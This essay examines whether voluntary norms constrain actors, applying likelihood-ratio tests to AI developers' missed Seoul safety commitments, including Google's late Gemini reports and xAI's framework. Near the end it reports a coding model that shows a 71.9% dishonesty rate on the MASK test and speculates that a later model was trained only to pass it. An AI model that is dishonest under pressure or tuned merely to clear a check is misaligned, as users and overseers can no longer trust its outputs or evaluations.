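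Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied norms that did disappear. In their 2012 account, a norm begins to decay when some states break it and nobody punishes them, which encourages others to break it too. The effect of an open rejection therefore depends partly on how other states respond. If they respond firmly, the norm may end up stronger, as the ban on torture arguably did.

A state can also resist a norm for decades without rejecting it. Jennifer Dixon's *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* identifies four ways of doing so: disregarding the norm, avoiding it, interpreting it and signalling support for it. It traces them through sixty years of Turkish statements about the Armenian genocide. Turkish officials came to argue, for example, that the Ottoman government had lacked the intent that the legal definition of genocide requires. In 2014 Prime Minister Recep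 Tayyip Erdoğan offered condolences to the descendants of the Armenians who had died, but Turkey still refuses to call the killings genocide. Its answers became more elaborate as the norm against genocide grew stronger abroad, so the effort is better evidence of what its audience expected than of any change in the Turkish position.

At the other extreme, a government may barely try to justify itself. In 2019 the United States became the only country besides Israel to recognise the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967, as Israeli territory. Drezner recounts that a senator asked Secretary of State Mike Pompeo how this differed from Russia's annexation of Crimea. Pompeo said that there was a legal doctrine on the point but "We don't have time to begin to go through it today." When journalists asked, his department cited no doctrine and repeated that no country may change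 another's borders by force. Pompeo still felt he had to claim that a legal argument existed, but he evidently expected few consequences for not producing it. The State Department's lack of a ready answer suggests that governments don't produce such excuses purely as a matter of routine.

Drezner cites the episode as an example of American hypocrisy, but he also thinks there are worse things in world politics. Farrell and Finnemore explain why open cynicism might be one of them. The easiest way for Washington to end its hypocrisy would be to stop talking about principles and admit that it acts in its own interest. They argue that this would signal to other countries that the United States no longer supported the order it leads. Those countries might then do the same, and trade and cooperation would suffer. Critics can at least hold a hypocritical government to the principles it professes,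 as the Czechoslovak dissidents held theirs to the covenants it had signed.

This is a good reason to prefer hypocrisy where critics can use the standard, but a weaker one where they can't, since a government may then take credit for a principle while ignoring it for decades. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a leader who openly rejects a rule may be weakening it or may have noticed that it was already weak.

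### Who can accuse whom

A government doesn't have to answer for hypocrisy until critics accuse it, and some critics can do this more effectively than others. Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, draws on feminist, queer and postcolonial theory to explain why. She first argues that people who make the accusation endorse the rule. People who accuse Canada of betraying its liberal values in its treatment of Indigenous peoples imply that those values describe the country accurately, or could. Critics who think that Canada was built on taking Indigenous land can't easily make that point by accusing it of hypocrisy.

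The charge of hypocrisy also draws attention to the character of the accused and away from the harm. In 1954 a letter to *The New York Times* attacked the Soviet Union for hypocrisy in ratifying the Genocide Convention while persecuting its own peoples. The letter thus criticised the Soviet government for joining a treaty that the United States did not ratify until 1988.

Millar argues that the charge of hypocrisy works well against people with little power. Opponents can call climate activists hypocrites for using fossil fuels, which nobody can easily live without. An Indigenous activist who rejects a state's authority may still have to claim rights from it. Millar also takes from queer theory the point that a gap between someone's public and private life may be a way of staying safe. This matters for the study of secrecy too, because people with little power may hide conduct that they don't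 think is wrong.

Millar still sees a use for the charge of hypocrisy, though she thinks it suits people who want to reform the existing order better than people who want to replace it. Governments that reject much of that order also make the charge. In *Imperialism, Hypocrisy and the Politics of International Law*, Knox (2022) argues that such accusations were central to the legal dispute over Crimea in 2014. Russia defended the annexation partly by pointing to Western support for Kosovo's independence, so its accusation was also an excuse.

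The torture case gives some support to the view that a government's response depends on who accuses it. China and Russia accused the United States of double standards for years with little visible effect, while complaints from European allies led to Rice's trip and the hurried closure of two prisons. The allies also had more to offer and to withhold, so their moral standing may not have been decisive. Either way, a government that ignores an accusation may be showing only that it doesn't need to answer that accuser.

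## Which behaviours would separate constraint from ritual compliance?

When a government explains a breach at length, the rule may be restraining it, or the explanation may be a formality. The explanation is likely under both accounts, so it does little to help us choose between them. We need behaviour that is much more likely under one account than the other. We can measure this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

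The rival explanations are constraint and ritual compliance, in which the actor appears to respect the norm but does what it would have done anyway. A third is that no norm exists.

### Putting numbers on an excuse

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an actor who seems to have broken a rule offers a careful justification with probability 0.9 if the norm constrains it, 0.75 if its compliance is ritual, and 0.1 if there is no norm. Suppose also that an actor gives up something valuable that the rule forbids with probability 0.4 if the norm constrains it and 0.05 if its compliance is ritual. To update a belief, we multiply the odds we started with by the likelihood ratio:

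*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

| Evidence | Hypotheses compared | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful justification | Constraint against no norm | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 90% |
| Careful justification | Ritual against no norm | 0.75 / 0.1 = 7.5 | 88% |
| Careful justification | Constraint against ritual | 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 | 55% |
| Costly restraint | Constraint against ritual | 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 | 89% |

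The justification is strong evidence that a norm exists but very weak evidence that it constrains. Someone who gave each of the three hypotheses a one-third chance before seeing the justification would afterwards give constraint 51%, ritual 43% and no norm 6%. Even when the norm constrains, we are much less likely to see restraint than a justification, but seeing restraint is far more informative.

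These results depend on the invented numbers. If a ritually compliant actor offered a careful excuse only 60% of the time, the ratio for excuses would rise to 1.5 and the probability of constraint to 60%. If such an actor gave up something valuable 20% of the time, perhaps for the publicity, the ratio for restraint would fall to 2 and the probability of constraint to 67%.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to use likelihood ratios to study a single historical case. They advise researchers to compare a hypothesis with specific rivals, not merely with its denial. Suppose detectives find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger who could not have got it, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Scholars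 who read excuses as a sign of constraint have often compared constraint with the absence of any norm, which is like comparing A with the stranger. Ritual compliance is more like the former spouse, because an actor that only wants to look faithful to a norm also has good reason to offer an excuse.

Fairfield and Charman also suggest measuring evidence in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The statistician I. J. Good, whom they cite, thought that people could not reliably judge a change in belief smaller than one decibel, which is roughly a shift from even odds to 5:4. The excuse in the example is worth 0.8 decibels, which is below Good's limit, and the act of restraint is worth 9. Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000, so even a clear act of restraint is far from decisive.

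Decibels from different pieces of evidence can be added only to the extent that each piece provides new information. In the example, it would take eleven or twelve independent excuses to match the evidence from one act of restraint. If a press office issues the same explanation twelve times, the repetitions add little evidence to the first.

Fairfield and Charman accept that any numbers researchers choose for such cases will be partly arbitrary. Others are more doubtful about the method. *Return to the Scene of the Crime* catalogues the complications that arise in weighing the evidence even in a simple murder. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defend the approach in *Understanding Bayesianism*, part of the same exchange. The doubts about the method are a good reason not to treat 55% or 89% as measurements. They matter less for deciding which behaviour to look for, because most plausible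 numbers would still make restraint that requires a sacrifice much stronger evidence of constraint than a well-written excuse.

### Eight tests

Each test below concerns behaviour that is more likely under constraint than under ritual compliance. An actor can fake all of these behaviours, though some are much harder to fake than others.

| Test | If the norm constrains | If compliance is ritual | How an actor can fake it |
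|---|---|---|---|
| Costly options forgone | It gives up something it wanted and could have had | It gives up only what it did not want | Cancel a plan that was already failing and credit the rule |
| Conduct inside the exception | It stops where its excuse stops | It goes as far as it likes | Choose an excuse broad enough to cover everything |
| Same reason for others | It accepts the reason from rivals and in later cases | It accepts the reason only when that suits it | Word the reason so that nobody else qualifies |
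| Explanation before the act | It explains while others can still object | It explains only after exposure | Announce a final decision as a proposal |
| Private records | Officials weigh the norm in private, for the reasons they give in public | They discuss advantage and presentation | Write memos for future readers |
| Insiders able to block | Reviewers sometimes stop or change a plan | Reviewers comment and the plan goes ahead | Send reviewers only the easy cases |
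| Repair afterwards | It makes good the damage and changes what led to it | It apologises and does the same again | Repair when it no longer costs anything |
| Response to a rejected excuse | It stops or changes the conduct | It looks for another excuse | Stop once the act has served its purpose |

A company whose reviewers can block a release in practice will probably also have private records that discuss the rule, so passing both tests is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests would be.

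### Giving something up

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a serious actor can set itself apart by sending a signal so costly that an unserious one would be unlikely to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *sink costs* when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They *tie their hands* when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a threat that voters will expect them to carry out.

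Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, applies this distinction to treaties. The burdens a government takes on before joining can screen out the insincere, while the consequences of a later breach can constrain those that have joined. By the same reasoning, the expense of hiring a large safety team may show that a company was sincere at the time, but it doesn't show what the company will do when the team gets in the way of a product. We would learn more from a case in which the company wanted to release something, could have done so, and held back.

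Judith Kelley studied a case in which states faced a fairly clear penalty for keeping a commitment. As Simmons recounts, from 2002 to 2006 the United States pressed other countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and those that refused risked losing military aid. Members of the court had already agreed to cooperate with it, so making this promise would break an earlier one. Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused and gave their existing obligations as the main reason, while Botswana gave in.

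A government that had joined the court only for show would have had little reason to risk the aid. Some of the governments that refused may have liked the court, and would have been unwilling to undermine it even if they had never signed anything. Still, they risked losing aid by refusing, whereas issuing a press statement carries no such risk, and Kelley's study is much better evidence of constraint than even the most careful excuse.

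Restraint is harder to interpret when we don't know how much the actor wanted the option. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a book about why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon against Iraqi troops in 1991. It would have been militarily useful, it need not have killed many civilians in the desert, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the United States won quickly without using one, so it may not have given up much by holding back.

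The strength of the norm is also in some doubt. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mostly consider whether the weapons would work. If so, American leaders may have had less to fear from voters than talk of a taboo suggests. The survey did not measure the attitudes of leaders or allied governments, and either group's attitudes could have been enough to hold the United States back.

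To check a claim of restraint, we need separate evidence that the actor wanted what it gave up. A budget, a finished prototype or a rival that profited from the same option would all help. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether a company delayed a product for safety reasons, as it says, or because the product wasn't ready.

### Keeping to the terms of the excuse

Most excuses imply a limit. If a government says it sent troops to rescue its citizens, that reason no longer applies once the citizens have left. The United States gave this reason for landing in the Dominican Republic in April 1965, but its troops stayed until September 1966, long after the evacuation. By then they belonged to an inter-American force, which gave them a separate justification. The rescue can explain at most why the troops landed, not why they stayed after the evacuation.

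Outsiders can often apply this test without seeing private records, but an actor can choose an excuse that sets no real limit. "National security" would have covered the whole Dominican operation, so staying within that excuse would not have been evidence of constraint. We should therefore give little credit for staying within an excuse that rules out nothing the actor wanted to do.

The same applies when somebody else uses the excuse. If a company says that a model is too weak to need a safety report, it should accept that argument from a competitor with a similar model. It should also publish a report when its own next model is stronger. An actor that treats its reason as a rule will sometimes be worse off for it, as Elster's consistency constraint would lead us to expect. The United States did badly on this test over the Golan Heights, when it kept condemning Russia's annexation of Crimea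 but could not readily explain how the two cases differed.

No two cases are exactly alike, so a clever spokesperson can usually find a difference between them. The best precaution is to write the reason down as a general rule when the actor first gives it, and to list the cases it would cover. If we wait until the next case arises, we will be tempted to accept whatever distinction the actor draws.

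### Explaining before acting

An actor that explains itself in advance lets critics object while the decision can still change, a risk it avoids if it explains itself only after a leak. Timing also matters because a stated reason cannot have caused the decision if nobody had thought of it until afterwards.

An explanation given in advance is good evidence of constraint only if it reaches people who might object and the actor can still change its mind. The Justice Department wrote its August 2002 memorandum on torture before the CIA first waterboarded a prisoner, but kept it secret, so nobody outside the government could challenge it. If a company invites comments on a release date it has already promised to customers, it is unlikely to change the date in response.

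Another sign of constraint is that somebody inside the organisation can say no to a product. Simmons notes that pressure to fit in with others can lead to superficial compliance, and a company may set up a safety board largely because its competitors have one. If compliance is ritual, such a board will hold meetings and write comments without changing the products or their release dates.

A board that has never blocked anything might still be powerful, because staff may drop or fix plans they know it would reject. We can tell such a board from a powerless one by comparing early drafts with what the company finally did, and by finding out what happened when the board and the sales department disagreed. It also matters who appoints the members and whether they can see the decisions they are supposed to review. If managers decide which cases go to the board, they can avoid a veto by withholding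 cases.

### What officials write in private

Officials have less reason to sound principled among colleagues than in public, so private records can help show whether a norm affected a decision. Tannenwald's 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo* sets out what such records should contain. If only material factors mattered, officials would discuss whether nuclear bombs would work, how many they had and whether the war might spread. If a norm mattered as well, they would also mention it. They might worry that using the bomb would outrage other people, or they might say that using it was simply wrong.

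American records from the Korean War contain both kinds of argument. The Joint Chiefs thought that the United States had too few atomic bombs to risk using them in Asia, that Korea offered few useful targets, and that a strike might prove indecisive and so weaken deterrence elsewhere. But in November 1950 a State Department officer warned that even if atomic bombs achieved the same military results as conventional ones, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". This is unusually good evidence because the officer saw a reason not to use atomic bombs even while assuming they worked as well as conventional ones.

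Much of the openly moral language that Tannenwald quotes dates from after the Korean War. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea from 1951, called most uses of nuclear weapons "the ultimate in immorality" in a book published in 1967. Dean Rusk, a State Department official during the war, said in an interview printed in 1989 that Americans would have "worn the mark of Cain" if they had destroyed Chinese cities. Fairfield and Charman recommend recording this kind of evidence as "this person said this", and then asking how likely the person was to say it under each hypothesis. A retired general might well have condemned nuclear weapons in 1967 even if the shortage of bombs was why the United States had not used them in Korea.

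In the documents from 1950, officials mostly treat the norm as something others would penalise them for breaking. That is still constraint if it changed the decision, since the definition does not require a moral motive. Whether it did is uncertain, because the military reasons supported the same decision. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, and that military factors alone can't account for how often officials brought it up. Some of those officials resented the taboo and wanted to get rid of it, which makes it harder to dismiss their references to it as posturing.

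Silence about a norm in private is ambiguous, since officials may not mention a norm they take for granted. Tannenwald addresses this partly by asking who had to justify their position. In 1945 the burden of proof was on the few officials who had doubts about using the bomb, but in later decades it shifted towards anyone who wanted to use nuclear weapons. A researcher can look for the same shift inside a company by asking whether staff need a special reason to skip a safety test or to run one.

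People who expect their messages to leak, or to end up in court, may write with those readers in mind. A formal memorandum praising the company's principles is therefore weaker evidence of constraint than a manager's complaint about how much money the company is losing by following them.

### What happens afterwards

Repair is easy to imitate because apologising takes little effort. If a company publishes a safety report a month after releasing a product, the report fills a gap in the record, but it can no longer inform the decision to release, and people have already used the product for a month. Delaying the next release until its safety report is ready would be better evidence of constraint.

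Even an expensive repair can be a way of paying to keep breaking a rule. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how a government that loses a case at the World Trade Organization can avoid retaliation by withdrawing the offending measure or by compensating the other side. If compensation is cheaper than giving up the measure, the government might pay and keep it, in which case the rule has made the breach more expensive but hasn't stopped it.

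Comparing an actor's conduct before and after its excuse is rejected is more direct, because the actor and the act stay the same. If the need for an acceptable reason was limiting the actor, its conduct should change after the rejection. If the excuse was only for show, the actor should offer another one and continue as before.

Simmons reviews research on what governments do after an international tribunal rules against them. By one estimate, they comply with about 90% of World Trade Organization rulings, though she adds that we know surprisingly little about compliance with trade law in general. Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel found that governments in territorial disputes were more likely to carry out the decision of an authoritative third party than an agreement they had reached themselves. A court ruling lets a leader who gives up land to a rival look law-abiding rather than weak.

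These findings suggest that losing an argument often changes conduct, at least when a respected body decides who has lost. This probably happens less often elsewhere, because governments are more willing to go to a tribunal when they can live with losing, although Mitchell and Hensel tried to allow for this in their statistical model. In the Nicaragua case, the United States was not willing to lose and rejected the court's authority. A trade case can also take so long that the losing government has already got most of what it wanted from the measure. When the conduct stopped therefore matters as much as whether it did.

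### Rules that ask for nothing new

An actor can do well on several of these tests because the rule is easy to follow. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen of their concerts and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

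Downs and colleagues call a treaty *deep* if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it, and they argue that many famous treaties were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, when the United States was building no new ones. Its successor, SALT II, allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but most of the early cuts in those chemicals came before governments ratified it.

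A rule that sounds strict may require little change in behaviour, depending on the baseline chosen. Meyer notes that the Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases from 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. By the time Russia ratified it, Russian emissions had already fallen greatly for reasons unrelated to the treaty. In talks on acid rain, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed.

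Downs and colleagues also explain why deep rules are harder to keep. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. As the agreed cut grows, each country's temptation to cheat rises faster than its benefit from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If states nearly always comply with a rule that nobody enforces, the rule may therefore require very little of them. Consistent with this, governments strengthened enforcement in world trade and in the European Union as the rules became more demanding.

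Some treaties do not fit, such as those late in the Cold War in which the superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and then to cut their strategic warheads by about 40%, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with what the old Soviet system would have done, and that system was disappearing. That is plausible, but it shows how much the judgement depends on the baseline, since a sceptic can always say that a state was about to change anyway.

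Before applying the tests to a company, we should therefore ask what it was doing when it made the promise and how its conduct was already changing. Downs and colleagues suggest using both as rough measures of what would have happened otherwise. A company that promises to run tests it already runs will explain itself in good time, keep to its exceptions and produce impeccable records without having to change what it does.

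### Actors who would have complied anyway

Even a demanding rule may attract only those who already meet it. Von Stein raised this screening problem about Article VIII of the IMF's treaty. Drug trials avoid it by assigning the drug at random, but nobody can assign treaties or safety pledges that way.

Von Stein gives two reasons for thinking that the signatories were different from the start. Countries that later signed had fewer restrictions than those that never did, even more than four years before signing. Countries also behaved best in the year they signed and then slipped somewhat. If they had removed their restrictions early to build a good reputation, she argues, they would have been unlikely to risk it so soon.

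Simmons and Hopkins tried to get closer to a drug trial by matching similar countries. They took 66 signatories and looked for non-signatories with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. Since a government's will to open up its economy is hard to measure, they used signs of it in other policies, such as whether it let capital move freely or had joined the GATT. Most non-signatories were poor matches. Their average estimated chance of signing was 2%, compared with 43% for the signatories.

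Simmons and Hopkins found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be anything from slight to very large. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured, as they acknowledge. The result still makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to screening.

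There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so we could not find forty matched pairs. It is more practical to follow the same actor over time and look for a moment when its promise became harder to keep. An actor that signed only because the rule suited it should then drop the rule, while one that the rule constrains should keep to it for at least a while. Kelley's case is also useful because the American threats came after many of the countries had joined the court. For a developer, the equivalent might be a rival suddenly releasing a better model while the developer's own model still has weeks of safety tests to go.

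### Restraint that nobody sees

An actor that abandons a plan because of a rule has nothing to explain, so there may be no announcement, complaint or public document. Tannenwald calls the causes of such non-events "notoriously difficult to pin down", even though she was studying decisions for which many secret records had become public.

In the earlier example, if we could see every act of restraint, failing to find one would lower a 50% belief in constraint to about 39%. Suppose instead that outsiders learn of only one such act in ten. A constrained actor then produces visible restraint with probability 0.04, and an actor engaged in ritual does so with probability 0.005. Finding an example is as informative as before, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still 8. But failing to find one lowers the belief only to 49%, so we can conclude almost nothing from a record that contains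 violations and excuses but no restraint.

A norm can also restrain behaviour so early that the data don't show it. After controlling for military strategy, Benjamin Valentino and colleagues found that ratifying treaties on the laws of war had no effect on how often armies intentionally killed civilians. Simmons objects that the treaties may have influenced the choice of strategy. If a government that has ratified is less willing to starve a besieged city, a study that compares only armies with the same strategy will miss that effect. Similarly, a developer's safety policy might lead it to drop a risky line of research long before there is a product to test.

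The restraint that becomes public is also a biased sample, because an actor that cares mainly about appearances will advertise every sacrifice it makes. Suppose that outsiders hear of all its acts of restraint but still only a tenth of those by a constrained actor. The probability of hearing about a sacrifice is then 0.05 for the first actor and 0.04 for the constrained one. The ratio falls to 0.8, so an announced sacrifice becomes slight evidence of ritual. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the example suggests giving more weight to a cancelled project that comes to light in an archive, a lawsuit or a former employee's account than to one the company announces.

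## How have AI companies explained missed voluntary safety commitments?

OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because the company had stronger ones. Google could not say the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025 without a safety report while announcing that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Over the next five months, Google had to give other explanations, first to journalists and then to British lawmakers.

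### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, deals with reporting and outside testing in several places:

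- Among a list of best practices, signatories undertake to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
- Under clause I, they assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Independent evaluators and home governments are given as examples.
- Under clause VII, they are open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
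- Under clause VIII, they "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks.

No clause sets a date by which a report on a new model must appear, and nobody enforces the commitments.

### Five months of explanations

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported that the spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

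The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". Google usually describes its safety tests in this document. Doshi said that such releases let Google collect feedback from limited use, and that the card would follow at the full launch. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to "get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

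Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a spokesperson who called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Google said it would publish a more complete report "once per model family", when it released the final version of the model. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document that reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. Google published a longer report in late June.

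On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published the letter in which sixty lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Nolan reported that the lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute. It told TIME that it had also shared the model with three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but admitted that the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March.

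| Date in 2025 | Google's explanation | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | We tested the model, and a report is on its way | Accepts the duty and asks for time |
| 3 April | The release is experimental, so the card can wait for the full launch | Applicability challenge |
| 17 April | We have not reneged, and a fuller report is due once per model family | Denial, with an applicability challenge |
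| 29 August | We are meeting our commitments, and UK AISI has tested the model | Denial |

Google never called the pledge mistaken or out of date, so it made no validity challenge. Its August reply was accurate but omitted the date, which made the testing sound more useful than it was. Tests that began after 25 March could inform later versions of the model, but not the decision to release it.

### Did Google break its word?

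Google has a better defence than the ones it gave. The promise to report capabilities has no deadline, so a report in April, or even June, arguably satisfies it. Under Clause I, companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The clause refers to companies' home governments, and Google's is American, so it didn't oblige Google to give a British institute anything before release.

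Governments have expected early access since the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the institute the promised access by late April 2024.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* allows for some of this looseness. It accuses Google of violating only the spirit of clause I, but of explicitly breaking clause VIII by not saying whether governments had tested the model. Clause VIII is the hardest for Google to explain away. Even if the clause is read as requiring only a general description of how outsiders take part, not details for each model, a company that has promised to explain the role of governments should be able to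 answer a direct question about it. Google took from April to late August to answer.

Google's 2023 promise to the White House was also more specific. Google promised reports, including safety evaluations, on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It had more or less placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in that category by advertising it as the best model available.

The Seoul pledge sets no deadline, and Doshi could have said so. Instead, she argued that the real launch was still to come, and so conceded that a safety report is due at launch, which is a stricter standard than anything in the Seoul text. Her explanation is some evidence that by 2025 developers shared a norm of publishing a report with each major model, and had not merely made similar promises.

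### How Google's conduct compares with its excuses

The norm may still have made little difference to what Google did. Outsiders can apply only a few of the tests that separate constraint from ritual compliance here, and Google did poorly on most of those. Its release to hundreds of millions of people went well beyond its exception for limited experiments. It also explained itself only after the release, when journalists asked.

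Google's response to criticism is harder to judge. When people objected to the "experimental" excuse, Google gave other explanations, as we would expect if its compliance were ritual. But it also published the card while still calling the model a "preview", although Doshi had tied the card to the full launch. Criticism may have led Google to publish some weeks earlier, but it had already said on 2 April that the report was forthcoming, so it may have planned to publish in April anyway.

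Which norm Google broke depends on why the card was late and thin. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, or had finished them and was holding back the results until a wider release. Google broke a norm about testing in the first case, and only a norm about reporting, which is less serious, in the second. Google says that it tested the model before releasing it, but we can't tell from a card published three weeks later when the tests took place.

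There is even less evidence about whether anyone inside Google could have stopped the release. Wang and colleagues could credit only Google and one other company with building safety reviews into their process before launch. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without the agreement of top executives.

OpenAI did better in one respect, because it kept to the limit that its excuse implied. It had justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report by saying that o3 and o4-mini were stronger, and it published a report for those two models when it released them two days later. Companies have other reasons to publish reports on their best models, so this is modest evidence that the norm constrained OpenAI. OpenAI had also been late that February, when it released its Deep Research tool without a report and published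 one 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's card.

### Google's later models

A company can make up for a late report by publishing the next one on time. In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate document on the model's severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). In a December post about its partnership with the UK institute, Google DeepMind (2025) also named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3. The lawmakers had asked for both. Their request may have led Google to change its practice, but by then Google also had legal duties in Europe and would soon have some in California.

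The improvement did not last, at least according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

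When the group asked about those evaluations, a spokesperson made another applicability challenge, saying that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further evaluations and was satisfied that the upgrade was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with a separate model card. The timing makes Gallagher suspect that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, though this is unproven. If it had, the first explanation was false, not just a generous reading of the rule.

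Even if the explanation was true, it rests on a weak reading of the framework, which refers to performance, not to whether the underlying model is new. Google DeepMind reported that the upgrade achieved gold-medal performance on theory problems from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, and chemical weapons are among the risks the framework covers. Solving olympiad problems is a long way from making a weapon, but such a jump is a good reason to test again.

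### xAI's missed deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments too, but explained much less. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and promised a finished version by 10 May. It missed that deadline, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported three days later. A summary of the story, AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, adds that the company gave no official explanation. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, for which researchers at rival companies criticised it, according to Fortune (2025).

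xAI published the finished framework in August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul. The framework barred xAI from deploying any model with a dishonesty rate of 50% or more on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%.

This time xAI did give a reason, saying that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding model that acts on its own. The excuse is also unconvincing because xAI had published the rule only a week before and could have included an exemption for coding models if it had intended one.

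A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. That could be a coincidence. If xAI trained the model until it passed, the rule changed what the company did, though perhaps only by improving a test score. The critic Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. If he is right, xAI could follow its rule exactly without reducing the danger the framework is supposed to address.

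xAI's silence in May suggests that it expected little punishment for being late, or thought that no excuse would help. Yet it did eventually publish, which a company wholly indifferent to its promise might not have done. The law is a rival explanation here as well. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in the same month as xAI's framework appeared, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code.

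Google was weeks late and explained more than xAI, which was months late. We would expect that pattern if the argument from excuses were right. But Google also has a much larger staff to write both reports and explanations, so we can't conclude much from comparing the two companies.

### What the audits counted

Journalists choose which broken promises to write about, so well-known cases may give a false idea of how often companies explain themselves. Several groups have instead checked many companies against the same list of promises. The Midas Project (2025) looked at the sixteen original Seoul signatories shortly after the February 2025 deadline and found that most had failed to meet every part of the promise to publish a framework.

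In late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute checked nine leading developers in June 2026. Seven had signed, and two of those, Mistral in France and Z.ai in China, had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline.

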